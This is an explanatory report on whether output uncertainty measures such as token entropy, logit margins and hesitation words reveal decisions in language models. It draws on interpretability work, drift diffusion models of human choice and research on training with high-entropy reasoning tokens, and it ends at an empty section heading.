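# Can output uncertainty signals reveal whether a language model is deciding or merely completing?

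## What entropy, margins and hesitation measure, and what deciding would mean

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text, and a chatbot uses one repeatedly to write a reply one word at a time. Anyone with access to these probabilities can measure how evenly they are spread at each step. Researchers often interpret an even spread as hesitation and a single strong favourite as a settled choice. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, using phrases such as "wait" and "maybe" that resemble human hesitation. These signs may show that a model is choosing between alternatives, or only that the text could plausibly continue in several ways.

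In this report, deciding means selecting among alternatives that the model represents, through a process in which whatever favours each alternative affects which one is selected. Completing means producing a continuation without making such a selection at that point. Neither definition requires consciousness or free will. The same model could do both, for example by deciding on a verdict in one sentence and then completing the next forty words based on that verdict.

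### From a text to a sampled token

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which the model GPT-4 handles as three tokens: "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists up through a stack of layers, and every layer revises them using information from the tokens before. The numbers at a given layer and token are the model's activations there. From the activations at the top of the stack the network computes one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

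pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which the person running the model chooses and which is not part of the network. At T = 1, the logits are used unchanged.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a model that has read "So long and thanks for" and has a four-word vocabulary. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax turns into probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. More often the program samples, which Jurafsky and Martin compare to rolling a die, so "the" would appear in about a third of runs. The program then adds the selected token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one. When it samples at an uncertain token, a random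 number drawn after the network has computed the probabilities determines which word appears.

Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, in bits:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is zero when one token is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The logit margin compares just two tokens:

m = z₁ − z₂ = ln(p₁ / p₂), at T = 1

The two forms of the margin agree because softmax divides both tokens by the same sum, which cancels in the ratio.

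An entropy means little without the temperature used to compute it. Suppose that only two tokens have any significant probability. If each has .5, the entropy is 1 bit and the margin between their logits is 0. If they have .9 and .1, the entropy is .47 bits and the margin is ln 9, about 2.2. Doubling the temperature halves that margin to 1.1, so the ratio of the probabilities falls from 9 to 3, the probabilities become .75 and .25, and the entropy rises to .81 bits. The model's layers, activations and original logits stay the same. Larger temperature changes have larger effects. Among the four words after "thanks for", "all" has a probability of .95 at a temperature of 0.1, and the entropy is about 0.3 bits. At a temperature of 100, each word has a probability of .25 and the entropy is 2 bits.

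### Equal numbers, unequal alternatives

Researchers often describe token entropy in the language of decision-making. *ARES* (2025), which uses the measure when training models by reinforcement learning, treats high entropy as "reasoning hesitation" and regards entropy as a property of the model's decision process. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) compute an entropy at every layer and interpret its rises and falls as decision strategies, in which the model expands or prunes its set of candidate tokens. A candidate here is only a token in the smallest set that together holds 60 per cent of the probability.

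Suppose a model has written "The house was very" and gives "big" and "large" a probability of .5 each. Another has written "On this evidence the defendant is" and gives "guilty" and "innocent" .5 each. In both cases the entropy is 1 bit and the margin is 0. If the split were .9/.1, both would have an entropy of .47 bits and a margin of 2.2. Ali and colleagues favour entropy partly because it stays the same when tokens swap probabilities, which suits a vocabulary with no natural order. But this property is a defect when the question is whether a model is deciding, because entropy doesn't reflect whether the tokens are synonyms or opposing verdicts.

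Some uncertainty measures take meaning into account. One, answer entropy, is computed by sampling the model's text many times from the same point and taking the entropy over the final answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) similarly distinguishes token entropy, which stays "entirely in token space", from methods that compare whole responses by meaning. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, measured next-token entropy just before the first word of an answer and warns that it reflects local dispersion, not uncertainty over the possible answers to the task. Small changes in how the prompt ends can shift it. For multiple-choice questions, Vera suggests computing an entropy or a margin over the option letters alone.

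Even when a model answers with a single option letter, entropy at that token may not reflect uncertainty between the options. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) had language models judge whether a body of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient, and at first asked for the verdict as a single letter. The most likely alternatives to the letter the model produced were punctuation marks and fragments of further text. The other three verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, at best about one chance in 26 billion, so any entropy at that token came from formatting.

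A margin between two chosen answers has the opposite problem, since it depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. If "yes" has probability .9 and "no" has .1, the margin is 2.2, the natural log of 9. The margin is the same if "yes" has .0009 and "no" has .0001, although the model will then almost certainly write something else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) base their whole study, *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, on the yes/no margin, and they accordingly describe it as a projection onto specified answers and decline to call it a belief.

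A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long ones. Hesitation markers are words and phrases in this text that read as doubt or reconsideration, such as "wait", "maybe" and "let me check". Counting them requires only the text. But a model can produce "wait" with a probability of .99 and an entropy close to zero, so the text can express doubt where the distribution contains almost none. A confident sentence can also depend on a random draw between two equally likely words.

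### Can a next-token predictor decide at all?

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that a system that predicts next tokens can only complete, so no measurement could find a decision in it. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, maps an input text to a probability distribution, and a sampling rule draws from that distribution. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, but Keshet does not count this as choice, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship" and nothing in the process deliberates, evaluates alternatives or commits to an outcome. The argument extends to reasoning models, which may produce several candidate explanations and keep the most frequent or most consistent one. They select by likelihood or by an outside scoring rule, without understanding the candidates as competing reasons. A model may assert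 in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two or to regard either as authoritative.

It is hard to dispute that a weighted die decides nothing, or that no reason favoured "guilty" over "innocent" if an even draw picked it. But Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which on that account requires states that mean something to the system itself. The definition of deciding given above requires much less. Keshet also claims that statistical correlations, not responsiveness to reasons, govern what models do, which bears on both responsibility and deciding. Keshet derives this claim about mechanism from the architecture and the training objective, not from experiments on the internals of trained models.

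Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the Redescription Fallacy. A brain can be described as a collection of firing neurons, but that doesn't show that it cannot think. Similarly, "it only predicts the next token" describes the form of a model's output and leaves open what computation produces it. To conclude that the model cannot decide, a critic would need evidence that a system of this description is inherently incapable of deciding. Millière and Buckner add that architecture, training objective, size and training data are often not enough to settle such questions, because the answers depend at least partly on what researchers find when they examine trained models.

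Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue for a similar position by appealing to function. Play-Doh started out as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because the manufacturer went on to optimise it as one. WD-40 remains a water displacer, no matter how many people use it as a lubricant, because there is little sign that the company ever reworked it for that purpose. Language models are like Play-Doh because, after learning to predict text, they are trained further to answer questions and give advice. The paper is arguing against Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what these models do. But Shanahan also holds that prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has never seen, so the two sides are closer than the title suggests. The argument gives a good reason to call a model a question-answerer,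 but it does not explain how the model gets from a question to an answer, since something whose function is to answer questions could do so by looking the answers up.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that converses like an adult human by retrieving prewritten replies from an enormous store. Millière and Buckner use it as the sceptical hypothesis that evidence about language models should try to refute. Suppose the store also held a probability for every possible next token, copied from a real model. Blockhead would then have the same token entropy and margins as that model at every step, without weighing any alternatives. The reply to Keshet therefore creates a problem for anyone who wants to infer decisions from entropy. If the output distribution doesn't determine which computation produced it, neither does any number calculated from it.

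A third possibility is that the model made the choice earlier and is only writing it out when it reaches the answer token. In Xu's second set-up, which dropped single-letter answers, gpt-oss-120b filled in a structured reply with a field for its reasoning followed by a field for the verdict. Across 279 replies, the probability of the verdict word had a median of 1.000 and never fell below .99998, an entropy of less than a thousandth of a bit. In 57 of those replies, the model took a side on a claim that the dataset labels as having conflicting evidence, and in none of the 57 was "conflicting" among the twenty most likely tokens. Xu's explanation is that the model had already committed to a verdict in the reasoning field, so the verdict token "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it".

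Conflicting evidence may have affected a model earlier even if the model is nearly certain when it gives its verdict. When Xu had four models list the evidence on each side before ruling, between 35 and 70 per cent of their one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims came after a list that contained opposing evidence. A model may also make an early choice without putting it into words. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Similarly, a model writing verse may choose a rhyme before it starts the line that ends with it. Low entropy at the answer therefore doesn't show whether the model decided earlier or never decided at all.

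### Four working tests

Because the distribution at a single token leaves so much open, evidence of deciding has to come from the parts of the definition: alternatives, factors that favour them, a selection, and an effect of that selection on what the model writes. The four tests below are this reference's own working criteria, not an established standard.

1. Alternatives: does the model represent rival answers, and not only rival wordings?
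2. Sensitivity: does the selection change when the reasons for it change?
3. Commitment: is there a point after which the answer stays fixed?
4. Causal role: does changing the supposed decision state change the output?

Token entropy and the logit margin provide evidence about alternatives and, if someone tracks them through a text, about commitment. To test sensitivity and causal role, an experimenter has to change something and observe the effect. A model that met all four criteria would be deciding in the modest sense, but that would not help answer Keshet's question about moral responsibility.

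"Guilty" and "innocent" pass the alternatives test, while "big" and "large" fail it. Rival answers may also exist inside the network without appearing in the output. Researchers look for them with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to studies that asked whether syntactic categories or sentence length could be recovered from a layer, and they caution that the mere presence of information needs careful interpretation. Probes have a further limitation for the alternatives test, because a probe that predicts the winning answer shows that the activations contain information about that answer, but not whether they ever represented its rivals.

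To test sensitivity, the experimenter changes the input. Stronger evidence for one verdict, or a higher payoff for one option, should shift the selection toward it, while reordering the options or rephrasing the question should leave the selection unchanged. This test brings the philosophical dispute closest to an experiment, because Keshet accepts that freedom consists in responding to reasons and does not depend on indeterminism, but denies that language models respond to reasons. However, even a thermostat responds to temperature, so passing the test is weak evidence of deciding unless the system also represents alternatives.

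Every finished answer has a commitment point, even if it is only the last token, so the informative part is where it falls. For a yes/no question, Zhang and colleagues place it at the first token where the margin favours the eventual answer by at least 2, a probability of about .88 between the two answers, and does not change sides before the answer becomes readable. This point can be identified only after the text is finished. An early lead is not enough. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the preferred action switched an average of 6.0 times per decision before it settled. Forced answering, which means cutting off the chain of thought and making the model answer at once, is another way to find the commitment point, and may place it elsewhere than the margin does. An answer that stays fixed from the first token technically meets the test but leaves no selection to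 observe.

The causal-role test is included because a state that can be read from a model may have no effect on what it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm. The usual intervention is steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs to see whether its output changes. Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed activations along the direction that separated calling a tool from not calling one, and the behaviour flipped in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. A hard enough push in any direction may disturb what a model writes, so such a result is more convincing alongside a control that uses a push of the same size in a random direction.

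Steering can also fail where probing works. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) from the models' activations, but steering along the directions the probes had found had a 0 per cent success rate across several architectures and model sizes. The suggested interpretation is that these directions correlate with the commitment process but don't drive it. Other activations might drive it, so a failed intervention rules out only one candidate for the decision state.

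## Human choices: what reaction time and confidence reveal

Psychologists who study human choice also have to infer a hidden process from its outputs. They usually record how long a choice took, and sometimes how confident the person was. For choices between two options, they have a well-developed mathematical account of how evidence, caution and time are related. It explains what reaction time reveals beyond the choice itself, and how researchers can misread it.

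### The drift diffusion model

Suppose someone watches a cloud of flickering dots and has to judge whether they are moving left or right overall. Each moment provides a little evidence, some of it misleading. According to the drift diffusion model, the person keeps a running total of this evidence. Evidence for "right" raises the total, evidence for "left" lowers it, and the person responds as soon as it reaches an upper or lower boundary.

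Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, review how researchers use models of this kind to study behaviour in traffic, and define the models' components. The drift is the average rate and direction of the total's movement, and it reflects the strength of the evidence. The boundaries set how much evidence the person requires before responding, so they represent caution. The total may start closer to one boundary than the other, which makes the response at that boundary faster and more likely whatever the evidence. Noise explains why the same person can respond differently to the same stimulus. Non-decision time covers everything outside the decision, such as seeing the dots and moving a hand.

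Over each short interval dt, the total X changes by

dX = v dt + σ dW

where v is the drift, dW is a random step and σ is the size of the noise. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), which is about fitting the model to data, puts the boundaries at 0 and a, so that a is the distance between them, and sets σ to 1. If the total starts halfway, at a/2, and drifts towards the correct answer, two formulas follow. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, give them in an equivalent form:

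ln(P / (1 − P)) = va

E[T] = (a / 2v) tanh(va / 2)

P is the probability of a correct choice and E[T] is the mean decision time, which excludes non-decision time. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows.

If v = 1 and a = 2, the log-odds of a correct choice are 2, which means 88 per cent correct. The total starts at 1 and finishes at 2 on 88 per cent of trials and at 0 on the other 12 per cent, so on average it finishes at 1.76, a gain of .76. It gains an average of 1 per unit of time, so the mean time is .76 units.

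Now suppose a second person has twice the drift and half the distance between the boundaries, so that v = 2 and a = 1. The product va is still 2 and the choices are still 88 per cent correct. But the total starts at .5 and finishes at .88 on average, and at a rate of 2 that gain of .38 takes .19 units. The second person has stronger evidence than the first but is less careful. An experimenter who recorded only their choices could not tell them apart, but their average decision times differ by a factor of four.

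Recorded reaction times also include non-decision time, which can hide the difference. If the hasty person took .57 units longer to see the dots and press the button, both people would have the same mean reaction time. Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove therefore also use the variance of the reaction times, which a constant delay doesn't change. The variance is .34 for the careful person and .02 for the hasty one. An experimenter can use the accuracy, mean and variance to solve for drift, boundary separation and non-decision time. This simple version of the model assumes an unbiased starting point and parameters that stay the same from trial to trial.

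The log-odds in these formulas are the same kind of quantity as a logit margin. A language model with a margin of 2 between two answers also splits their combined probability .88 to .12. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that without response times, the drift diffusion model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing an option depend only on how much more the person values it than the alternative. AI developers often use Bradley–Terry to learn from people who compare pairs of outputs. A comparison shows which output someone prefers but not how strongly, and once the person chooses the same way nearly every time, further choices add little information. Decision times, however, keep getting shorter as the preference grows. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear reward functions, the error from choices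 alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while adding response times makes the growth polynomial. Their main analysis assumes the boundary is known, though, and a hasty rater would look like one with strong preferences.

This depends on the parameters measuring what their names suggest, which researchers test by changing one thing at a time. For heard sentences, *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow (“good enough”) processing* found a higher drift when the sentence was plausible, and a wider separation between the boundaries when the instructions stressed accuracy over speed. Such instructions do not always affect only the boundaries. In *Autistic and non-autistic children’s perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, instructions to be accurate widened the boundaries and left the drift unchanged, as expected, but also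 lengthened non-decision time. *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited* reports that in several other studies such instructions changed the drift too. Reaction time can therefore separate caution from evidence only as well as the model describes the task.

### Confidence and changes of mind

In some experiments, people report their choice and their confidence at the same moment. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016) gave four people about 9,000 trials each of the moving-dots task. The analysis uses only the first 5,000 trials from one participant, who later began to report high confidence on nearly every trial. Participants moved a handle to one of four targets whenever they were ready. Each direction, left or right, had one target for high confidence and one for low. A high-confidence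 answer earned 2 points if correct and lost 3 if wrong, while a low-confidence answer earned or lost 1. High confidence was therefore the better bet when the chance of being right was above two-thirds. The participants' estimated thresholds were between .71 and .78, so they were a little more cautious than they needed to be.

When the motion was stronger, people were more accurate, faster and more often confident. Van den Berg and colleagues explained all three with a variant of the model in which two running totals, one for left and one for right, race each other. The first to reach its bound determines the choice. Confidence depends on how far behind the losing total is and on how long the race took. Strong motion usually brings a total to its bound quickly, so a late finish suggests that the evidence was poor. Versions that based confidence only on the gap, or only on the time, fitted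 every participant worse. The full model still overestimated confidence when the motion was weakest.

On some trials the hand set off towards one target and then swerved to another. These changes of mind happened on 2.0 to 8.8 per cent of trials, depending on the person, and more of them concerned confidence than direction. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move, but the brain takes time to process motion and start a movement, so roughly the last 400 milliseconds of what participants saw came too late to influence their first choice. In the model, the totals keep accumulating this evidence for a few hundred milliseconds, and the person switches if the balance moves far enough. The dots support this explanation, because when people switched direction, the late motion had tended to favour the side they switched to. For three of the four participants, the switches also corrected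 mistakes more often than they spoiled correct answers.

Most studies of confidence ask about it after the choice, when people may be using evidence that arrived too late to affect that choice. Their confidence may then not match their accuracy, and it can seem to come from a separate process of self-assessment. In these data, final confidence distinguished right from wrong first choices better than initial confidence did, although a single mechanism in the model could account for both.

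Delayed evidence probably does not fully explain changes of mind. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, the experimenters told 11 people to respond only after the stimulus had ended. The participants still changed their minds on 3 per cent of trials, and many reversals came more than 450 milliseconds after the stimulus had gone, which is late for evidence held up by processing delays. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, the stimulus stayed on the screen after patients had started to respond, and they changed their minds on about 10 per cent of trials. A model in which evidence kept accumulating after the decision could predict when these changes would happen.

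The participants in the moving-dots experiment easily meet the first two of the four working tests. They chose between two rival answers, not two wordings of one answer, and both their choices and their confidence followed the strength of the motion. They meet the commitment test less clearly, because the start of their movement gives a visible commitment point, but the wrong one on trials where they switched direction. The test of causal role is the hardest to meet, because the experimenters changed the dots and not the running total. The evidence that such a total drives human choices comes from the model's fit and, as van den Berg and colleagues note, from recordings of neurons in monkeys and rats. Such recordings can show that neural activity follows the evidence without showing that the choice depends on that activity.

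### Are fast choices intuitive?

The drift diffusion model starts from a process and predicts reaction times. Reverse inference goes in the other direction, inferring a mental process from a measurement such as a fast response. A choice can be fast because it is easy, so speed alone doesn't show that the choice was intuitive. Researchers who work with dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slow deliberation, have been especially tempted to infer intuition from speed.

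The best-known dispute about this concerns generosity. In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak reported experiments with a public-goods game, in which each of four players receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each unit given returns half a unit to every player, including the giver. Giving therefore helps the group but leaves the giver worse off. Faster responders gave more, which Rand and colleagues took as a sign that people are intuitively cooperative and become more selfish when they reflect.

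Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) objected in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that the speed of a choice depends on how much better one option seems than the other. They imagined an experiment on whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. If most of the ales on offer are better than the bourbons, people will choose ale more often and more quickly. Another experimenter with worse ales and better bourbons would find the opposite, even with the same participants.

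Krajbich and colleagues then showed the same thing with real choices. In a dictator game, one person divides money between themselves and someone else who has no say. Twenty-five people each made 70 choices between a selfish division and a more generous one. Selfish choices took 2,822 milliseconds on average and generous ones 3,100, so by the logic of reverse inference, selfishness would be the intuitive response. But the participants chose the selfish option 64 per cent of the time, and the more often someone chose it, the larger the gap in that person's reaction times. The researchers estimated from each person's choices how much that person valued money for the other player, and used this to calculate the strength of that person's preference on each trial. Stronger preferences went with faster choices. At a given strength of preference, selfish and generous choices did not differ significantly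 in speed. A sample of 25 could have missed a small difference, but strength of preference could explain the original gap without two kinds of thinking.

A made-up example shows how a single process can produce such a gap. Suppose someone makes 100 choices with the boundaries 2 apart. In half of them the drift is 1 towards the selfish option, and in the other half it is 0 because the person is indifferent. The first 50 choices take .76 units on average, and about 44 are selfish and 6 generous. The other 50 split evenly and take 1 unit on average, the slowest possible average for this boundary. With an unbiased start, the model predicts the same mean time for both outcomes of any one choice. Yet the selfish choices average about .85 units overall and the generous ones .95, because most of the generous choices come from the half in which the person was indifferent.

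The choice of trials alone can create this kind of result. Krajbich and colleagues also studied 41 people who chose between $25 now and a larger sum later. In the full set of trials, which was well balanced, choices to take the money now were not significantly faster than choices to wait. When the researchers kept only the trials on which the immediate payment was relatively attractive, choices to take the money now were significantly faster (1,152 milliseconds versus 1,257). This gap disappeared once they controlled for the difference in value.

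A more direct test used the public-goods game again but varied the return, which is the amount every group member receives for each unit given. Each of 175 people made a decision at each of three returns. If strength of preference explains the reaction times, faster people should give more than slower people when giving is attractive and less when it is not. The table compares the faster and slower halves of the participants at each return.

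| Return per unit given | Average contribution | Faster half gave | Slower half gave | Compared with the 2012 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% | Reversed |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% | No significant difference |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% | Replicated |

Rand, Greene and Nowak had used a return of 0.5, so this experiment did not reproduce their finding under their own conditions. Krajbich and colleagues suggest this is because the original participants gave slightly more than half of their money on average, while the new participants gave slightly less. That fits their theory, but it is an after-the-fact explanation of a small difference between two samples. The reversal at 0.3 is stronger evidence, because faster people should have given more at every return if generosity were always the fast, intuitive response.

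Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge that none of this rules out a general tendency to be generous or selfish, and that models with a single process can include such a bias. In the drift diffusion model, the bias could be a starting point closer to the generous boundary, so the person would often choose generously and fast without using a separate intuitive system. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, found that many studies of social preferences use reverse inference, identifying a process from response speed, and warn that this may be problematic. They recommend models that predict choices and times together, and experiments that vary both time pressure and task difficulty.

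### Putting people under time pressure

Besides measuring reaction times, Rand, Greene and Nowak ran experiments in which some people had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. This design is better in principle because the experimenter changes the time available instead of only observing how long people take. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. When they included everyone randomly assigned to a group, those under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait. In the same analysis of the original data, those under time pressure gave 8.6 points more.

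In the replication, 65.9 per cent of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while 7.5 per cent of the other group responded too early. When the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the time limit, as the original analysis did, the time-pressure group gave 10.37 points more. But this removes slow responders from the time-pressure group and keeps them in the other. That can easily bring back the problem with reverse inference, because if people who choose quickly also tend to give more, for whatever reason, the groups will differ even if time pressure has no effect. Including everyone avoids that bias, but it may understate the effect of real time pressure, since two-thirds of the people told to hurry missed the deadline.

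Later work has not fully settled the matter. *Is intuition really cooperative?* tried to solve the problem of missed deadlines and reported that time pressure did increase cooperation, which its authors believed was the first such result from outside Rand's group. In a meta-analysis, Kvarven and Strømland (2020) found a small positive effect of intuition on cooperation across many kinds of experiment. The effect depended entirely on six experiments that encouraged people to rely on emotion instead of reason, and without them there was no statistically discernible effect. The case for intuitive generosity now looks weak, and the fact that generous people sometimes answer fast adds little support.

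### The reply from dual-process theorists

In a commentary on *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) accept that researchers cannot label a response intuitive or deliberative just because it was fast or slow. They call this mistake the labelling fallacy and point out that many dual-process theorists had already rejected it. Rand himself had co-authored a 2015 paper titled "Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective". They object that Krajbich and colleagues wrote as if the criticism applied to dual-process theories in general, when some use reaction times differently.

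Their main example is a type of problem that sets a statistic against a stereotype. Participants learn, for instance, that there is a 99.5 per cent chance that Paul is a nurse, but the description of Paul sounds more like a doctor. Most people go with the stereotype, but De Neys and Glumicic found that they took about five seconds longer to do so when the statistic conflicted with the description than when the two agreed. People who went with the statistic also slowed down when there was a conflict. On this theory, noticing a conflict between two initial answers starts deliberation, and neither answer is intuitive or deliberative in itself.

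Pennycook and colleagues admit that a drift diffusion model can also explain why conflict slows people down, since conflicting evidence makes the options harder to separate. They think the effect of a less extreme statistic is harder to explain this way. When the statistic was, for example, 700 lawyers and 300 engineers instead of 995 and 5, the extra time for stereotypical answers shrank, but the time for answers that followed the statistic stayed about the same. In their explanation, people have to override the stereotype before they can follow the statistic, and the stereotype is equally strong in both versions. Some people who follow the stereotype never notice the conflict, and a less extreme statistic makes it easier to miss.

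This use of reaction time is more careful because it relies on how the times change when the experimenter changes one part of the problem. It does not show that people have two kinds of thinking. Pennycook and colleagues claim only that such patterns are as easy, or perhaps easier, to explain with a dual-process theory, and they cite a drift diffusion model that includes two processes. Their other evidence includes a link between how right a first answer feels and how long people keep thinking about it. Both sides agree that the speed of a single response cannot identify the process behind it.

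A slow response isn't necessarily a well-considered one, either. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 students on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents instead of 5. The correlation between time and accuracy was weak, though it should have been strong if mistakes came from an unwillingness to think. On two of the three puzzles, correct answers did not take reliably longer than the tempting ones. Stupple and colleagues suggest that some people think hard but lack the mathematics, while others know enough to answer quickly and correctly. Some may also spend the extra time finding reasons for an intuitive answer they already have.

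### Why a token has no reaction time

A slow human choice may come from careful deliberation or from near-indifference between the options. A logit margin close to zero also seems to describe near-indifference, but it does not indicate a slower choice, because a standard language model sends every token through the same number of layers. It does as much computation per layer when one token has a probability of .99 as when two tokens have .5 each. The time a reply takes depends on the hardware and the length of the text, and does not measure how long the model took to select a word.

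A language model's output distribution is like a record of human choices without reaction times. A margin of 2 could come from a careful person with weak evidence or a hasty person with strong evidence, and a language model may have nothing that corresponds to evidence accumulation or a boundary. Researchers have tried using the layer at which an answer first becomes readable and the length of the chain of thought as substitutes for reaction time. Both can vary between questions, as human reaction times do, but inferring deliberation from a longer chain of thought is the same reverse inference as inferring it from a slower human choice.

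## High-entropy tokens in mathematical reasoning

In a long chain of thought, a language model is almost certain of most tokens (low entropy) and unsure of a few (high entropy). Several research groups have proposed that the model decides how to continue at the high-entropy tokens. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

### Training on the most uncertain fifth

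In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded the entropy of more than a million tokens as the reasoning model Qwen3-8B answered questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American school students. About half the tokens had an entropy below .01, and a fifth had an entropy above .672. Assuming natural logarithms, .672 is about .97 bits, the entropy when two tokens have probabilities of .6 and .4.

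They then averaged the entropy of each common token across its appearances. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest averages. "Suppose", "assume", "since", "thus" and "however" had some of the highest, as did hesitation markers such as "wait". Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens forks because they seem to set the direction of the reasoning, while low-entropy tokens complete what is already under way. This resembles the distinction between deciding and completing, but they define forks by entropy alone. Because the top 20 per cent of tokens by entropy count as forks, the texts would contain forks even if none of them affected an answer.

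To test the idea, the researchers used one temperature at the forks and another everywhere else. Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced scores more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave much better results than raising it at the other tokens, which could turn the text into nonsense because a half-finished word usually has only one acceptable ending. The experiment shows where a model can safely vary what it writes. But it changed all the forks at once, so it can't show that any particular one affected the answer.

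In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the answers. Training raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in failed ones. Developers usually apply this to every token, but Wang and colleagues applied it only to the 20 per cent with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

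| Base model | Tokens used in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | All | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Top 20% by entropy | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Top 20% by entropy | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Top 20% by entropy | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 |

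Training on only the highest-entropy fifth of tokens, rather than all of them, left the smallest model's scores about the same and raised those of the two larger models. When the smallest model was trained on only the other four-fifths, its scores were much lower.

Some of this follows from the math of softmax. When training raises a token's probability, the gradient on its logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is .01 when p is .99, and .5 when p is .5. Tokens the model is already sure of therefore contribute little, whether or not the uncertain ones are decisions. This doesn't explain why the larger models improved when training left those tokens out. Wang and colleagues suggest that leaving them out encouraged exploration. Responses also became longer, by about 1,400 tokens on average for Qwen3-32B, which may have helped.

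In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) call any position where the entropy exceeds a threshold a "decision point". They made four comparisons, each between a model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. Given the same preceding text, the two versions had different most probable tokens at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions. At these positions, the trained version's most probable token was typically the original's second most probable, and the original's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

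Akgül and colleagues let the original model write but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This recovered the trained model's accuracy exactly, as it had to, because the resulting text is what the trained model would have written. A more informative version substituted the trained model's token wherever the original's entropy was high, without using any information about where the models disagreed. It matched the trained model for one of the four pairs and came close for another, while intervening at 1.2 to 8.3 per cent of tokens. Random substitutes did no better than leaving the text alone, and often did worse. The tokens at a few uncertain positions can therefore determine whether a model solves a problem, although entropy only identified the positions and the trained model supplied the better tokens.

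*Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes high-entropy moments as forks where the model must make "a non-trivial decision". In the paper's data, average entropy did not distinguish good responses from bad ones, but the total entropy of the most uncertain 0.5 per cent of tokens did. A model trained on the fifth of the examples with the highest totals scored 31.3 per cent on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 23.9 per cent for a random fifth and 31.8 per cent for all the examples. However, a longer response has more tokens in its top 0.5 per cent, and a model trained on the longest fifth scored 29.1 per cent. Much of the apparent benefit of training on difficult decisions may therefore come from training on longer responses.

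### Turns without entropy, and entropy without turns

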